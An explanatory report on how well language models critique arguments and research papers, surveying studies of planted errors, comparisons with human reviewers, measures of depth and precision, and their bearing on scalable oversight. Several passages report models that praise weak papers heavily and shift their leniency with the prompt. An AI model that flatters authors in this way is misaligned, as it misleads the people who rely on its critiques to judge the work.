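# Do language model critiques of arguments find real reasoning flaws or only surface issues?

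## What makes a criticism substantive and how it is measured

A critique is a text that describes what is wrong with another text. Teachers critique student essays, referees critique research papers, and grantmakers critique the analyses behind funding decisions. People now also ask language models for critiques. A critique contains one or more criticisms, each of which is a single objection to one aspect of the text. Some criticisms expose an unsupported claim or a faulty inference. Others are about spelling, or ask for more detail in words that would fit almost any document.

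A language model is a computer program that produces text using patterns learned from a very large amount of existing text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers train the program on examples rather than writing its abilities by hand. When it makes mistakes, the training procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections inside it until its output improves.

A user gets a critique by giving a model the text and a written instruction, called a prompt. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) tried a one-sentence prompt asking for a journal referee's report and a 978-line prompt. Some models also get tools. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) gave three models a command line, web search, and each paper's text, figures, supplementary files and code where these existed. They blocked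 the publisher's sites to stop the models from looking up the published reviews, and asked for at most five criticisms per paper, each with supporting quotations.

### Five kinds of comment

A comment on an argument can be praise, an edit, a generic request, a false objection or a substantive criticism. The memo below and the comments on it are invented examples.

> In January 2024 the town put speed cameras at the twelve junctions that had the most injury crashes in 2023. Crashes at those junctions fell from 40 in 2023 to 28 in 2024. The affect is clear: the cameras prevented twelve crashes. Cameras at every junction in town would therefore cut injury crashes by 30%.

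The memo's causal claim rests on a drop between one year and the next, and the reasoning has three flaws. The memo gives no figures for junctions without cameras, so a reader cannot tell whether crashes fell all over town in 2024, perhaps because the winter was mild. The town also picked the twelve junctions at their worst, and a junction that has had an unusually bad year tends to have a better one next, even if nothing is done (statisticians call this regression to the mean). Finally, the memo's last sentence applies a result from the most dangerous junctions to quiet ones, where there are few crashes to prevent.

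| Kind of comment | Example |
|---|---|
| Praise | "A clear and persuasive memo that makes good use of data." |
| Edit | "'Affect' should be 'effect'." |
| Generic request | "Please add more detail on the methodology and discuss limitations." |
| False objection | "The memo has no crash figure from before the cameras went in." |
| Substantive criticism | "There are no figures for junctions without cameras. If crashes fell by 30% there too, the drop is no evidence that the cameras worked." |

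The edit and the generic request are both surface comments, but the generic request is harder to recognise because it looks like a demand for rigour. One test is whether it would fit equally well under a different memo. The scoring guide in *ActReview* (2026) instructs raters to mark down requests for more details or a clearer method that give no concrete guidance. The guidelines in *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?* (2026) class "You should address the lack of technical novelty in this paper" as explicit but vague. Recipients of that comment would know they must do something but would have to guess what.

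The false objection is factually wrong, since the memo does contain the earlier figure. *ReviewScore* (Ryu, Jang and colleagues, 2025) calls such comments "misinformed." In reviews of research papers, it defines a claimed weakness as misinformed if it is incorrect or relies on an incorrect premise about the paper, and a question as misinformed if the paper already answers it.

A substantive criticism is true of the text and, if the author accepts it, weakens the conclusion or calls for new evidence or reasoning. Length and polish are poor guides to whether a criticism is substantive. *Beyond Human-Likeness* (Yang, Thelwall and He, 2026) points out that a fluent, detailed report can miss a paper's most consequential weakness, while a short question can draw on deep knowledge of the field.

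### Correctness, significance and evidence

To rate individual criticisms, Kim and colleagues asked working scientists for three separate judgments.

Correctness is whether the problem exists in the text rather than in a misreading of it. The raters also required the criticism to be clear. Significance is whether fixing the problem would meaningfully improve the text or change its conclusion. Its three levels are significant; marginally significant, which covers typos and style; and not significant, for comments the reviewer should have left out. Sufficiency of evidence is whether the criticism includes enough support, such as quotations or references, for a reader to check it.

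Raters judge a criticism's significance only if it is correct, and its evidence only if it is also at least marginally significant. Among the criticisms of the memo, the false objection fails on correctness. The edit is correct, since the misspelling is real, but only marginally significant. The request for more methodology is correct only in the weak sense that more detail is always possible, and a strict rater would give it the lowest level of significance. The comment about junctions without cameras is correct and significant, and it would also pass on evidence if it quoted the memo's figures, which all come from the twelve junctions with cameras.

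In a cascade, significance is averaged over correct criticisms only, so a critic who makes many false objections can still score well on it. For example, if four of a critic's ten criticisms are correct and all four are significant, the critic scores well on significance, but the author still has to deal with six incorrect criticisms. Kim and colleagues therefore also measured the share of all criticisms that passed all three tests at the highest level.

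### Detection rate and precision

Ratings of this kind cover only what a critic wrote, not what it missed. To measure what it missed, researchers need a text with known flaws. They then compute the detection rate (also called recall or sensitivity), which is the share of those flaws that the critic reports. Precision is the share of the critic's criticisms that are correct. A criticism of something that is not a flaw is a false alarm.

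Suppose a model returns five comments on the memo. Three are the spelling edit, the generic request and the false objection from the table. The other two are the point about junctions without cameras and a new one, that the town chose its junctions after a bad year. If only reasoning flaws count, two of the five comments are correct, so precision is 40%. The memo has three such flaws and the model found two, so the detection rate is 67%. Both figures depend on the counting rule. A study that also gave credit for the spelling edit would report 60% precision. A generous marker might decide that "discuss limitations" covers the leap to quiet junctions, which would raise the detection rate to 100% even though the model never mentioned quiet junctions.

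A critic can do well on one measure and badly on the other. A critic that raised twenty objections to the memo, including all three real flaws, would have 100% detection but 15% precision. One that raised only the missing comparison would have 100% precision but 33% detection.

A similar trade-off appears in real tests. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, run without extended reasoning, made 704 comments and caught 66 of the errors, while a commercial tool called Reviewer3 made 125 comments and caught 30. Dividing catches by comments gives 9% and 24%, but these figures don't measure precision, because the papers already had other flaws and nobody checked whether the remaining comments were right. The number of comments also does not fully explain the number of errors caught, since GPT-5.5 with high reasoning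 made fewer comments (512) and caught more errors (71).

Zubeldia and colleagues measured both error detection and false alarms. They planted errors in some copies of a paper, left another copy clean, and checked whether the definite problems that each system reported in the clean copy were real. Most systems had a false-alarm rate under 10%. The best systems found about three quarters of the planted mathematical errors in astrophysics papers, but mathematics was also the main source of false alarms. The overall detection rates combine surface errors with substantive ones, because the planted errors range from a typo to an abstract that contradicts the body of the paper.

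### The human baseline

A detection rate of 50% looks better when compared with how people do. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent test papers to 607 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*, each paper with nine major and five minor methodological errors planted. On the first paper, the reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors, or 29%. Short training courses barely helped. The review article *The Peer Review Process* describes an earlier experiment by Godlee, Gale and Martyn in which no reviewer found more than five of eight planted errors.

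Human reviewers also make false objections. Ryu and colleagues had 15 graduate students in AI check the human reviews of 40 papers submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine-learning conference. They found that 15.2% of the weaknesses reviewers listed and 26.4% of the questions they asked were misinformed. A similar rate of false objections from a model would still be a defect, but authors already face it from human reviewers.

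A model's results in one study cannot be compared directly with people's results in another, because the papers and the errors differ. A fair test gives both the same texts and specifies which people to compare the model with. Kim and colleagues therefore compared each model with the best-rated and the worst-rated human reviewer of the same paper.

A fair test cannot treat the human reviews as an answer key. Deng, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoReviewBench*, sorted review comments into 23 categories and found that a single reviewer covered about five of them, and all of a paper's reviewers together covered about nine. A criticism that no human made may well be correct, but a study that scores models by their overlap with human reviews will penalise them for making it.

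### Relying on critiques that people cannot check

AI safety researchers have a further reason to care about the quality of critiques. As AI systems take on harder work, people will find it harder to tell whether the work is right. Methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors are called scalable oversight, and one proposal is to have a model point out the flaws in another model's output. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes an encouraging early result from 2022, in which people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when Saunders and colleagues showed them model-written critiques than they did unaided.

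Errors in a summary are fairly easy to confirm once someone points them out. With harder material, the reader may have to take the critique on trust. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites early evidence that reliance on AI tools encourages automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output without enough scrutiny. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told participants that a model was right most of the time but not always, and let them research its answers online. The participants became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones.

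Readers' trust in a critique seems to depend on what the critic shows them. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) gave people an AI fact-checking assistant. When the assistant displayed its verdict, explanation and confidence, people relied on it too much. When it displayed only search results and quoted evidence, they trusted it more appropriately. Checking a factual sentence is simpler than judging an argument, but the result is a good reason to rate a critique's evidence separately from its correctness.

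Oversight also requires that a critic reject a text for the right reason. A critic that rejected the camera memo for lacking an earlier crash figure would reach the right verdict through a false objection, and we shouldn't expect it to do as well on the next memo. *FindTheFlaws* therefore separately tests whether a model can tell that a solution is flawed and whether it can identify the actual error.

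### How researchers study critiques

The simplest method is coding, which means sorting comments by topic or form and counting them. Yang and colleagues split reviews of ICLR papers into individual weaknesses and questions, and labelled whether each weakness was supported by evidence and reasoning or merely asserted. Coding can show that a critic writes mostly about presentation, but it cannot show whether a comment is true.

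Planted flaws give a clear detection rate but are less realistic than natural ones. Litvak does not know how common the planted types of error are in real papers. A language model wrote the errors in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), so they may lean towards mistakes that other language models notice easily. The choice of flaws also affects the detection rate a good deal. In Litvak's test, all seven errors that no system caught were omissions, which Litvak had made by deleting information from the paper. The missing comparison in the camera memo is a similar kind of flaw.

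In an audit, researchers run a critic on published work without planting errors, then check each alleged error by hand. This measures precision on real errors but not the detection rate, because nobody knows how many errors the papers contain. Field trials give critiques to people doing their ordinary work. Yang and colleagues cite one at ICLR in 2025, in which feedback from a model led human reviewers to write more specific and actionable comments. Such a trial measures how people use critiques, not whether the critiques are correct, because people can also act on bad advice.

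Expert ratings are the most direct way to measure a criticism's significance. They are also the main option where no answer key exists, as with philosophical arguments. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) rates critiques of such arguments on centrality, strength and correctness. Because experts disagree, these studies report inter-rater agreement, which is how often independent raters give the same rating. In the study by Kim and colleagues, a second scientist rated 908 of the criticisms. The two raters agreed 85.8% of the time on correctness and 88.0% on evidence, but only 59.9% on significance, which was rated on a three-level scale.

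Some of that agreement is due to chance, which statisticians correct for with the formula (observed − expected) / (1 − expected), where "expected" is the agreement that chance alone would produce. Cohen's kappa, the usual version, is only 0.28 for correctness. Raters apparently marked nearly nine criticisms in ten correct, and two people answering at random in that proportion would agree about 80% of the time, which leaves little room to do better than chance. Gwet's AC1, another version, assumes much less chance agreement when ratings are this lopsided, and it is 0.82. For significance, kappa is 0.31 and AC1 is 0.44. Experts therefore mostly agree on whether a problem exists but often disagree on whether it matters, which is much of the difference between a substantive criticism and a surface comment.

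Expert ratings take a long time to collect (469 hours for Kim and colleagues), so many studies instead use a model judge, a language model that rates critiques. When Ryu and colleagues tested eight models on spotting misinformed review points, the models' agreement with human experts ranged from kappas of 0.3 to 0.4. Scores from a model judge therefore deserve less weight than human ratings unless the study has checked the judge against people on the same task.

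## What model comments are about: counts of topics, praise and suggested edits

The largest comparisons of model and human critiques sort comments into categories and count them, a method called coding. They mostly use papers from machine-learning conferences, above all ICLR, because those conferences publish their reviews. The counts only partly support the view that models offer little beyond praise and edits. Models do praise too much, especially older and weaker ones, but remarks about wording and presentation are more common in human reviews.

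### Overlap with human comments

Liang and colleagues (2024) measured how often GPT-4 and a human reviewer make the same point, using 3,096 papers from *Nature*-family journals and 1,709 ICLR submissions. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the overlap averaged 30.9% for the journals and 39.2% for ICLR, about the same as the overlap between two human reviewers. Liang and colleagues also asked 308 researchers about the comments, and 57.4% rated them helpful.

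Overlap with human comments is weak evidence that a model's comments are correct, because two readers can misread a paper in the same way. A request to compare a new method with more baselines (existing methods it should beat) will also match some human comment on many machine-learning papers, whether or not the comparison would change anything.

Longer reviews also overlap more with other reviews. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026) had three models review 50 papers from ICLR 2026 and 31 from the journal *Nature Communications*, using the versions that the human reviewers had seen. On the ICLR papers, OpenAI's GPT-5 raised 52% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised, while a single human reviewer raised 27% of the weaknesses that the other human reviewers had raised. But a typical GPT-5 review contained 36 separate points,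 including strengths, while a typical human review contained 11. When the team compared equal numbers of weaknesses, GPT-5 was roughly level with a human reviewer.

GPT-5 raised 46% of the human reviewers' concerns that a model judge had labelled essential, 34% of those labelled recommended and 12% of those labelled minor. This is some evidence that models find more than surface issues, though it depends on the judge's labels being accurate and the human reviewers being right.

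### Praise and criticism

In *Automatically Evaluating the Paper Reviewing Capability of Large Language Models*, Shin, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on 685 papers that ICLR had rejected. The human assessments listed about twice as many weaknesses as strengths (2,448 against 1,241), whereas the models listed about as many strengths as weaknesses.

The prompt may explain part of this, because its template had three blank slots each for strengths and weaknesses. The two Llama models averaged 3.17 strengths and 3.15 weaknesses. The human lists also came from meta-reviews, in which a senior reviewer justifies the decision, so weaknesses were bound to outnumber strengths. The models' lenient verdicts are harder to explain this way. GPT-4o, the harshest model, recommended rejecting only 28% of these papers, and the most lenient recommended rejecting fewer than 1%.

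Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Merits and Defects of LLMs in Automatic Review Generation*, compared reviews of good and bad papers. They had five models review 1,683 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference. They chose papers that had scores at the top, middle or bottom of the range and on which the human reviewers largely agreed. They measured content with a program that extracts entities, meaning names of scientific things such as tasks, methods and metrics. The table gives the average number of entities per review for ICLR 2025.

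| Section of the review | Good papers | Weak papers |
|---|---|---|
| Strengths, human | 6.04 | 3.47 |
| Strengths, GPT-4o | 6.99 | 7.28 |
| Weaknesses, human | 9.12 | 13.68 |
| Weaknesses, GPT-4o | 3.70 | 3.91 |

For good papers, GPT-4o's strengths sections had 16% more entities than the human ones, and its weaknesses sections had 59% fewer. For weak papers, its weaknesses sections had 71% fewer. Human reviewers praised less and criticised more as the papers got worse, while GPT-4o's reviews changed little.

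Entity counts are higher for comments with more technical terms, but technical vocabulary is a poor measure of substance. The most damaging comment on the camera memo, that it has no figures for junctions without cameras, contains hardly any technical terms. Some other models matched or exceeded the human counts in places. GPT-4o's criticism barely increased when the papers were much worse. That is more informative than its low totals, because plain wording would not explain it.

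Newer models do respond to quality, at least in their scores. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026), GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed 300 ICLR 2026 papers on matched topics. A third had been rejected, a third accepted as posters, and a third accepted as talks, a distinction ICLR gives to few papers. GPT-5.4 and Claude gave accepted papers a median score of 6 and rejected papers a median of 4, the same as the human reviewers. Gemini's medians were higher, at 8 and 6. The human reviewers rated talks significantly above posters, but none of the models did.

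Fichtl and colleagues counted stock phrases of approval such as "highly recommend" and "significant contribution." These appeared in 47 of 50 ICLR reviews by Llama 4 Scout, 21 of 50 by Qwen3 and 16 of 50 by GPT-5, compared with 44 of 192 human reviews. GPT-5's rate (32%) is not far above the human rate (23%), and its reviews were more than seven times as long, so they had many more chances to include such a phrase. Only some models, then, seem to praise heavily.

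How favorably a model reviews a paper also depends on its instructions. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini score ICLR papers, using sample papers as a guide to each score, and it gave half of them an 8. When they told it to act as the most critical reviewer on the committee, it gave only 7% an 8, but it gave 73% a 6. The harsher prompt removed the flattery but did not make the model much better at distinguishing between papers. Counts of ordinary reviews cannot show whether a model adjusts its praise to what the author seems to want.

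### Edits and requests for new work

Zhu and colleagues also sorted comments on 1,441 papers from ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022 by theme. Clarity of presentation accounted for 24% of the weaknesses that human reviewers listed but only 5% of those that GPT-5-mini listed. The model listed proportionally more weaknesses in technical implementation (31%, against 24% for humans) and slightly more in theoretical analysis (19% against 16%). The presentation theme includes complaints about missing related work, so the human 24% is not all copy-editing. Even so, the figures indicate that the model did not mainly suggest edits.

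Fichtl and colleagues found a similar difference in what reviewers asked authors to do. Human reviewers attached a recommendation to 69% of the weaknesses they listed, while the three models did so for 97% to 100%. The human recommendations were more often for clarifications or changes to the text, and the models' were more often for further experiments or analyses.

A request for an experiment is more substantive than a request to reword a paragraph only if the result could change the paper's conclusion. "Add more baselines" takes a reviewer almost no effort to write and fits most machine-learning papers. The newest models also make this complaint often. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez grouped the weaknesses in their 300 papers into 14 themes and found that inadequate comparison with baselines was especially common in the model reviews, while the human reviewers more often objected that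 a paper had neglected computing costs. Some of those papers surely did lack an important baseline, but the counts don't separate them from papers where the request was automatic.

Specificity is a partial check on this. Fichtl and colleagues automatically scored how abstract the reviews were, with lower scores meaning finer detail. For the ICLR papers, GPT-5's reviews averaged 60.7, human reviews 68.4, and the other two models' reviews about 70. GPT-5 also referred to figures, tables, sections and equations far more often than the human reviewers did, whereas Llama rarely pointed to a particular place in the paper. GPT-5's requests, at least, usually came with details of the paper at hand, though a detailed request can still be unnecessary.

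### Novelty and validity

The best-known complaint about the content of model reviews is that they neglect novelty. Shin and colleagues labelled each strength and weakness by its target, such as the method or the experiments, and by its aspect, such as validity, clarity, novelty or impact. The models often praised novelty but hardly ever criticised it. For three of the models, the team reports how well the model's choice of aspects matched the human choice. The score runs from 0 to 1, combines detection rate and precision, and treats the human labels as correct. All three models scored 0.95 for weaknesses about validity, but for weaknesses about novelty DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini scored 0.12 and Llama-405B scored 0.01.

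*Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) applied the same labels to newer models and to the team's own reviewing system, which reads a paper three times before writing its review. When listing weaknesses, human reviewers still put more weight on clarity and novelty, while the team's system and GPT-5.1 put more on validity.

The size of the gap varied widely between models. The team measured it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of reviews divide their comments among the aspects in the same proportions and grows as the proportions differ more. For comments on weaknesses, GPT-5.1 had a divergence from human reviewers of 0.491, slightly worse than the 0.441 of the much older GPT-4o mini, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were both at about 0.09. Newer models are therefore not reliably closer to human reviewers in what they criticise.

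Not every count shows that humans criticise novelty more than models do. Zhu and colleagues found that novelty made up less than 5% of weaknesses for both human reviewers and GPT-5-mini. Their categories may explain this, because they filed missing related work under presentation, and a reviewer who thinks a method is too close to earlier work may write that the paper fails to discuss that work. In the 300-paper comparison, two of the 14 themes concerned limited novelty, but the researchers singled out neither as a notable difference. *PeerCheck* (2026) counted common words and found that human reviewers stressed experiments while three models stressed theory, which fits poorly with newer models' frequent comments about baselines. Results about particular topics seem to depend heavily on which models are tested and how researchers define the categories.

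Overlooking novelty would matter less when a model judges arguments than when it reviews conference papers, which are expected to add something new. The camera memo could be unoriginal and still be sound. Its three reasoning flaws all concern validity, the aspect that models criticise most.

### How deep the criticisms go

Topic labels do not capture how a reviewer argues. Yang and colleagues tried to measure this using 11,560 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, their 46,748 human reviews, and one model-written review of each paper.

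The team first classified each weakness by the kind of knowledge it concerned, using four categories that Anderson and Krathwohl devised for educational goals. Applied to the camera memo, the categories look like this:

- Factual weaknesses concern missing or wrong information ("The memo does not name the twelve junctions").
- Procedural weaknesses concern methods and experiments ("The town should have counted crashes over several years").
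- Conceptual weaknesses concern assumptions, interpretation and contribution ("A fall from one year to the next does not establish a cause").
- Metacognitive weaknesses concern how well a text recognises its own limits and importance ("The memo does not acknowledge that quiet junctions may differ").

Yang and colleagues call conceptual and metacognitive weaknesses higher-order. On average, 45.1% of the weaknesses that humans identified were higher-order, compared with 37.9% of those the model identified. The model focused more on procedure. The difference held for accepted, rejected and withdrawn papers.

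Higher-order comments are not necessarily substantive, however. A coder could easily classify the comment that the memo has no figures for junctions without cameras as procedural, because it is about method, yet it undermines the memo's whole conclusion. A remark that the memo "lacks a theoretical framework" would count as conceptual even though it is vague.

The second classification used the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of the parts of an argument. Each weakness received a score for the highest-ranking part it contained. The examples in the table are again about the memo.

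| Score | Part | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claim only | "The memo does not show that the cameras worked." |
| 2 | Data: the evidence for the claim | "All its figures come from junctions with cameras." |
| 3 | Warrant: why the evidence supports the claim | "Without a comparison, the cameras' effect looks the same as a fall in crashes all over town." |
| 4 | Backing: wider support for the warrant | "Traffic researchers compare treated and untreated sites for this reason." |
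| 5 | Rebuttal: an answer to a counterargument | "The town may say that nothing else changed in 2024, but it offers no evidence." |

The score excludes Toulmin's remaining part, the qualifier, which expresses how certain the claim is. The weaknesses written by humans averaged 1.58 and the model's averaged 1.75. Both averages are low, and a typical weakness from either source was a bare claim or a claim with some evidence. The model scored slightly higher mainly because its weaknesses included warrants about 12 percentage points more often.

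The model's reviews also contained more deep questions, about causes, mechanisms and assumptions, and more questions that required authors to connect several parts of their work. Human reviewers asked more questions that pointed towards a concrete revision. This seems at odds with Fichtl and colleagues' finding that model reviews include a recommendation for nearly every weakness, although the two teams studied different models and different parts of the review.

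These figures are all shares, and the model listed more weaknesses, about 13 per review compared with about seven in the human reviews. Multiplying by the shares gives roughly five higher-order weaknesses in a model review and three in a human one. An author would therefore have received more higher-order criticisms from the model, along with many more of the other kind.

### A prompt that asked for expert criticism

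Yang and colleagues then tested whether better instructions would change the balance. They gave the model an "expert" prompt for 600 papers, divided equally among accepted, rejected and withdrawn submissions. They kept the same output format but stressed the importance of the research, the fit between claims, methods and evidence, alternative explanations, and robustness.

| Measure, on the 600 papers | Human reviewers | Ordinary prompt | Expert prompt |
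|---|---|---|---|
| Argument depth (1 to 5) | 1.58 | 1.77 | 2.96 |
| Higher-order weaknesses | 44.6% | 37.7% | 40.6% |
| Questions that guide revision | 43.7% | 36.4% | 30.7% |

The expert prompt changed the form of the criticisms far more than their content. Their depth rose well past the human level, but the share of higher-order weaknesses rose less than halfway to the human level, even though the prompt included a direct request for them. The reviews also listed fewer weaknesses, under eight each, so the number of higher-order weaknesses per review probably fell from about five to about three. A reader who took elaborate reasoning as a sign of insight would have overestimated the improvement.

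The researchers used Gemma3-27B, an open model that they could run on their university's computers but that is well behind the leading models of 2026. One of those might respond quite differently to the same prompt. The team also generated the reviews from the PDFs that were on the conference site when they collected the data. If authors had already revised a paper in response to its reviewers, the model would have had fewer of the original problems to find.

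In the main analysis, Gemma also classified the criticisms, including its own. The team checked 150 weaknesses and 150 questions against human labels. Gemma agreed with people 78% of the time on whether a weakness was higher-order (kappa 0.54), but only 65% of the time on whether it contained a warrant or something stronger (kappa 0.31). That is weak support for the small difference in depth under the ordinary prompt. A second model, Qwen3-32B, agreed with people much more often on these two judgments, at 86% and 89% (kappas of 0.72 and 0.73). Most of the main differences between human and model reviews kept the same direction when Qwen wrote the reviews, coded them or did both, so the directions are more reliable than the exact figures.

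### Deep but false

Suppose a model wrote this about the camera memo: "The memo has no crash figure from before the cameras went in. It reports 28 crashes in 2024, and without an earlier figure nobody can tell whether crashes fell. The town may say that residents have noticed an improvement, but impressions are not data." The objection would score 5 for depth because it has evidence, a warrant and a rebuttal, but it is false because the memo gives the figure for 2023. Shin and colleagues state that they did not consider whether the strengths and weaknesses they counted were correct.

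Teo and colleagues tested the same reviewing systems for both topics and error detection, and the system closest to human reviewers on topics did not find the most errors. That system was AgentReview, which simulates a panel of reviewers. The team's own system raised weaknesses on topics less like those of human reviewers. But when the team planted contradictions in published AI papers, it caught more than 70% of those that affected a paper's main claims, about four times as many as the next-best system. The underlying model accounts for part of that lead. The team's system ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and the others on OpenAI models, and one of the others improved considerably when the team switched it to Claude.

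## Experiments that alter a paper's reasoning or only its wording

Researchers can change an argument to test whether a critic's objections depend on it, which they cannot learn by counting comments. Suppose the town writes in an improved camera memo that crashes fell by 30% at the twelve junctions with cameras and by 10% at twelve similar junctions without them, so the cameras probably prevented some crashes. A researcher makes two altered copies. In the first, crashes at the junctions without cameras also fell by 30%, but the conclusion is unchanged. The second copy keeps the facts but replaces "fell" with "declined" and misspells a few words. A critic that follows the reasoning should object that the comparison in the first copy doesn't support the conclusion, and should treat the second copy much like the original.

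A language model's output tends to vary whenever its input changes at all, so a new complaint about the broken memo might have appeared even if the reasoning had been left intact. The reworded copy shows how much a critique changes when only the wording changes.

### Breaking the link between results and conclusions

Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, ran this comparison on 133 papers accepted at machine learning and language processing conferences. They describe a paper's reasoning as four layers. A method produces results, the results support conclusions, and the conclusions together support a finding, which is the paper's claimed contribution. A finding is sound only if every layer beneath it is sound and gives it enough support. Judging the method takes outside knowledge, but checking whether the results support the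 conclusions mostly takes a careful reading of the paper, so a critic can't do this just by remembering facts about the field.

GPT-4o-mini did the damage. It extracted each paper's findings, conclusions and results, and mapped which supported which. It then broke a link connected to the most important finding and edited the relevant passages so that the text still read smoothly. It made three kinds of change, illustrated here with the camera memo:

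- It stretched a finding beyond the conclusions, by turning a correlation into a cause, reversing the direction of a cause or removing a condition (the memo now claims that cameras work everywhere, not just at dangerous junctions).
- It added an unsupported result to a conclusion ("and pedestrian injuries fell even further").
- It weakened or negated a result and left the conclusion alone (the 30% fall becomes 11%).

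Phi-4, a smaller model, made the harmless copies. In some, it switched sentences between active and passive voice or changed between American and British spelling. Others had small language errors or a rearranged layout. The final set contained 391 broken copies and 540 harmless ones. Three postgraduate researchers checked a sample of 92 broken copies and judged that 90% of the edits damaged the paper's soundness, although they often disagreed about individual edits.

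Twelve automatic reviewers then assessed the originals and the copies. Most were general-purpose models with either a generic prompt or a conference's own guidelines. The others were a system of several cooperating models and two models fine-tuned on peer reviews. Dycke and Gurevych measured the number of comments about the research logic, the share of statements that were positive, and the overall score. For each measure, they calculated the average change from the original paper to the altered copy. If a reviewer noticed the broken reasoning, its reviews of those copies should have had more comments on logic, less praise and lower scores than its reviews of the copies with harmless changes.

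None of the twelve showed a statistically significant difference on any of the three measures. The researchers also ranked the reviewers by the size of the effect:

z = |average change for broken copies − average change for harmless copies| / standard deviation of the changes for harmless copies

A fine-tuned model called Reviewer2 had the highest score averaged over the three measures, at 0.126. GPT-4.1 with the generic prompt scored 0.078. These scores mean that breaking a paper's central argument changed the reviews by about a tenth of their ordinary variation or less.

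### How a reviewer could notice a flaw without moving the average

The reviewers may still have mentioned some of the planted flaws. Dycke and Gurevych looked for an average shift in the reviews and chose not to search them for each flaw, reasoning that a reviewer has many things to weigh and cannot mention everything. Reviews vary so much that a modest average shift is hard to see.

By a rough calculation, a difference of about 0.13 standard deviations between the 391 broken and 540 harmless copies would just reach significance, before any correction for running many tests. Suppose the number of comments on logic typically varies by three between versions of a paper, and the reviewer catches the flaw in one broken paper in five and adds one comment each time. The average would then rise by 0.2 comments, or about 0.07 standard deviations, which the test would probably miss. The experiment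 therefore rules out a reviewer that reliably catches such flaws and changes its verdict because of them, but not one that catches a minority of them.

The researchers checked that their method could detect an attentive reviewer by building an artificial one. It paraphrased a model's review of the original paper, added a comment about the planted flaw and lowered the score. This artificial reviewer scored 1.702 and passed every significance test. But detecting it was easier than detecting a real reviewer, because reusing one review left much less random variation to obscure the effect.

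The study had no human comparison either, and some of the edits were subtle. One edit changed a claim that a system beat text-only baselines and earlier speech models into a claim that it beat all existing models. A busy human referee could easily miss that. The models are also old by late-2026 standards, and the researchers shortened papers that were too long for a model, which may have removed some of the evidence.

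### Errors that undermine a paper's main claims

In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether a model can point to the passage that contains an error. They started with 623 papers accepted at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each listed the main claims of every paper and then wrote one error to undermine each claim. The models were instructed to write conceptual errors that fitted their surroundings and that a reader could detect from the text alone. An error could involve changes in several places.

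The researchers then discarded most of the errors. They first removed any that were invalid or that a fresh copy of the model that inserted them judged too easy. In the final filter, a fresh copy was told that a claim in the altered paper had been broken and tried to find the error. The team kept only the errors that this copy missed. Of the 9,154 errors that GPT-5 wrote, 7% survived these filters. After discarding papers that would not compile, the team sampled one error per paper, for 713 altered papers in all.

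Five models read the finished PDFs and returned up to ten suspicious excerpts each, with the most serious first. The table shows how often those excerpts included the planted error.

| Model | First excerpt only | First three | Up to ten | Median number of excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 39.1% | 9 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 35.2% | 9 |
| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 23.4% | 4 to 5 |
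| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 21.5% | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.8% | 4 |

The models that found more errors also returned more excerpts. GPT-5 returned about 8.5 per paper, so a reader would have to check roughly 22 excerpts for every planted error it found. Some of the other excerpts may have pointed to real errors already in the papers.

These figures understate how well the models could find an ordinary planted error, because the last filter removed every error that the inserting model could find. In that filter, GPT-5 found 726 of 1,358 errors (53%), even though it had already discarded those it rated too easy. Gemini found 1,411 of 2,971 (47%). Both models had the advantages of information that there was an error and access to the paper's source files.

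GPT-5 also found 31% of the GPT-5 errors in the final test, even though a copy of it had missed them all during filtering. This may be due to chance variation between runs or to more lenient scoring in the final test, which accepted either a close match in wording or a model judge's verdict. When Litvak reran models three times on psychology papers, the extra runs found no additional errors, which makes lenient scoring a more plausible explanation.

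Xi and colleagues compared the automatic score with human judgements, and it matched them in 246 of 253 cases where two annotators agreed on whether a model had found the error. However, a model can find the right passage without explaining what is wrong with it. For example, it could highlight the memo's sentence about junctions without cameras because the figure looked odd, but fail to identify that the cameras' apparent effect had disappeared.

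*FindTheFlaws*, by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, tests both skills on shorter texts. Its five sets of worked solutions cover medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban. Experts verified the correct solutions and marked the specific errors in the flawed ones. The verified solutions are a cleaner control than unaltered published papers, which may contain undetected errors. Models' results varied widely between subjects, and on some tasks experts did better than the best models of early 2025.

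### Clinical trials and the human baseline

Newer models have done far better on a different set of planted errors. In an October 2026 preprint, Brian and colleagues tested 15 models on the papers from Schroter and colleagues' *BMJ* experiment. According to Geekweek's Polish news report *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, the human reviewers had found 27% of the planted errors, while the models found between 53% and 96%. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest rate.

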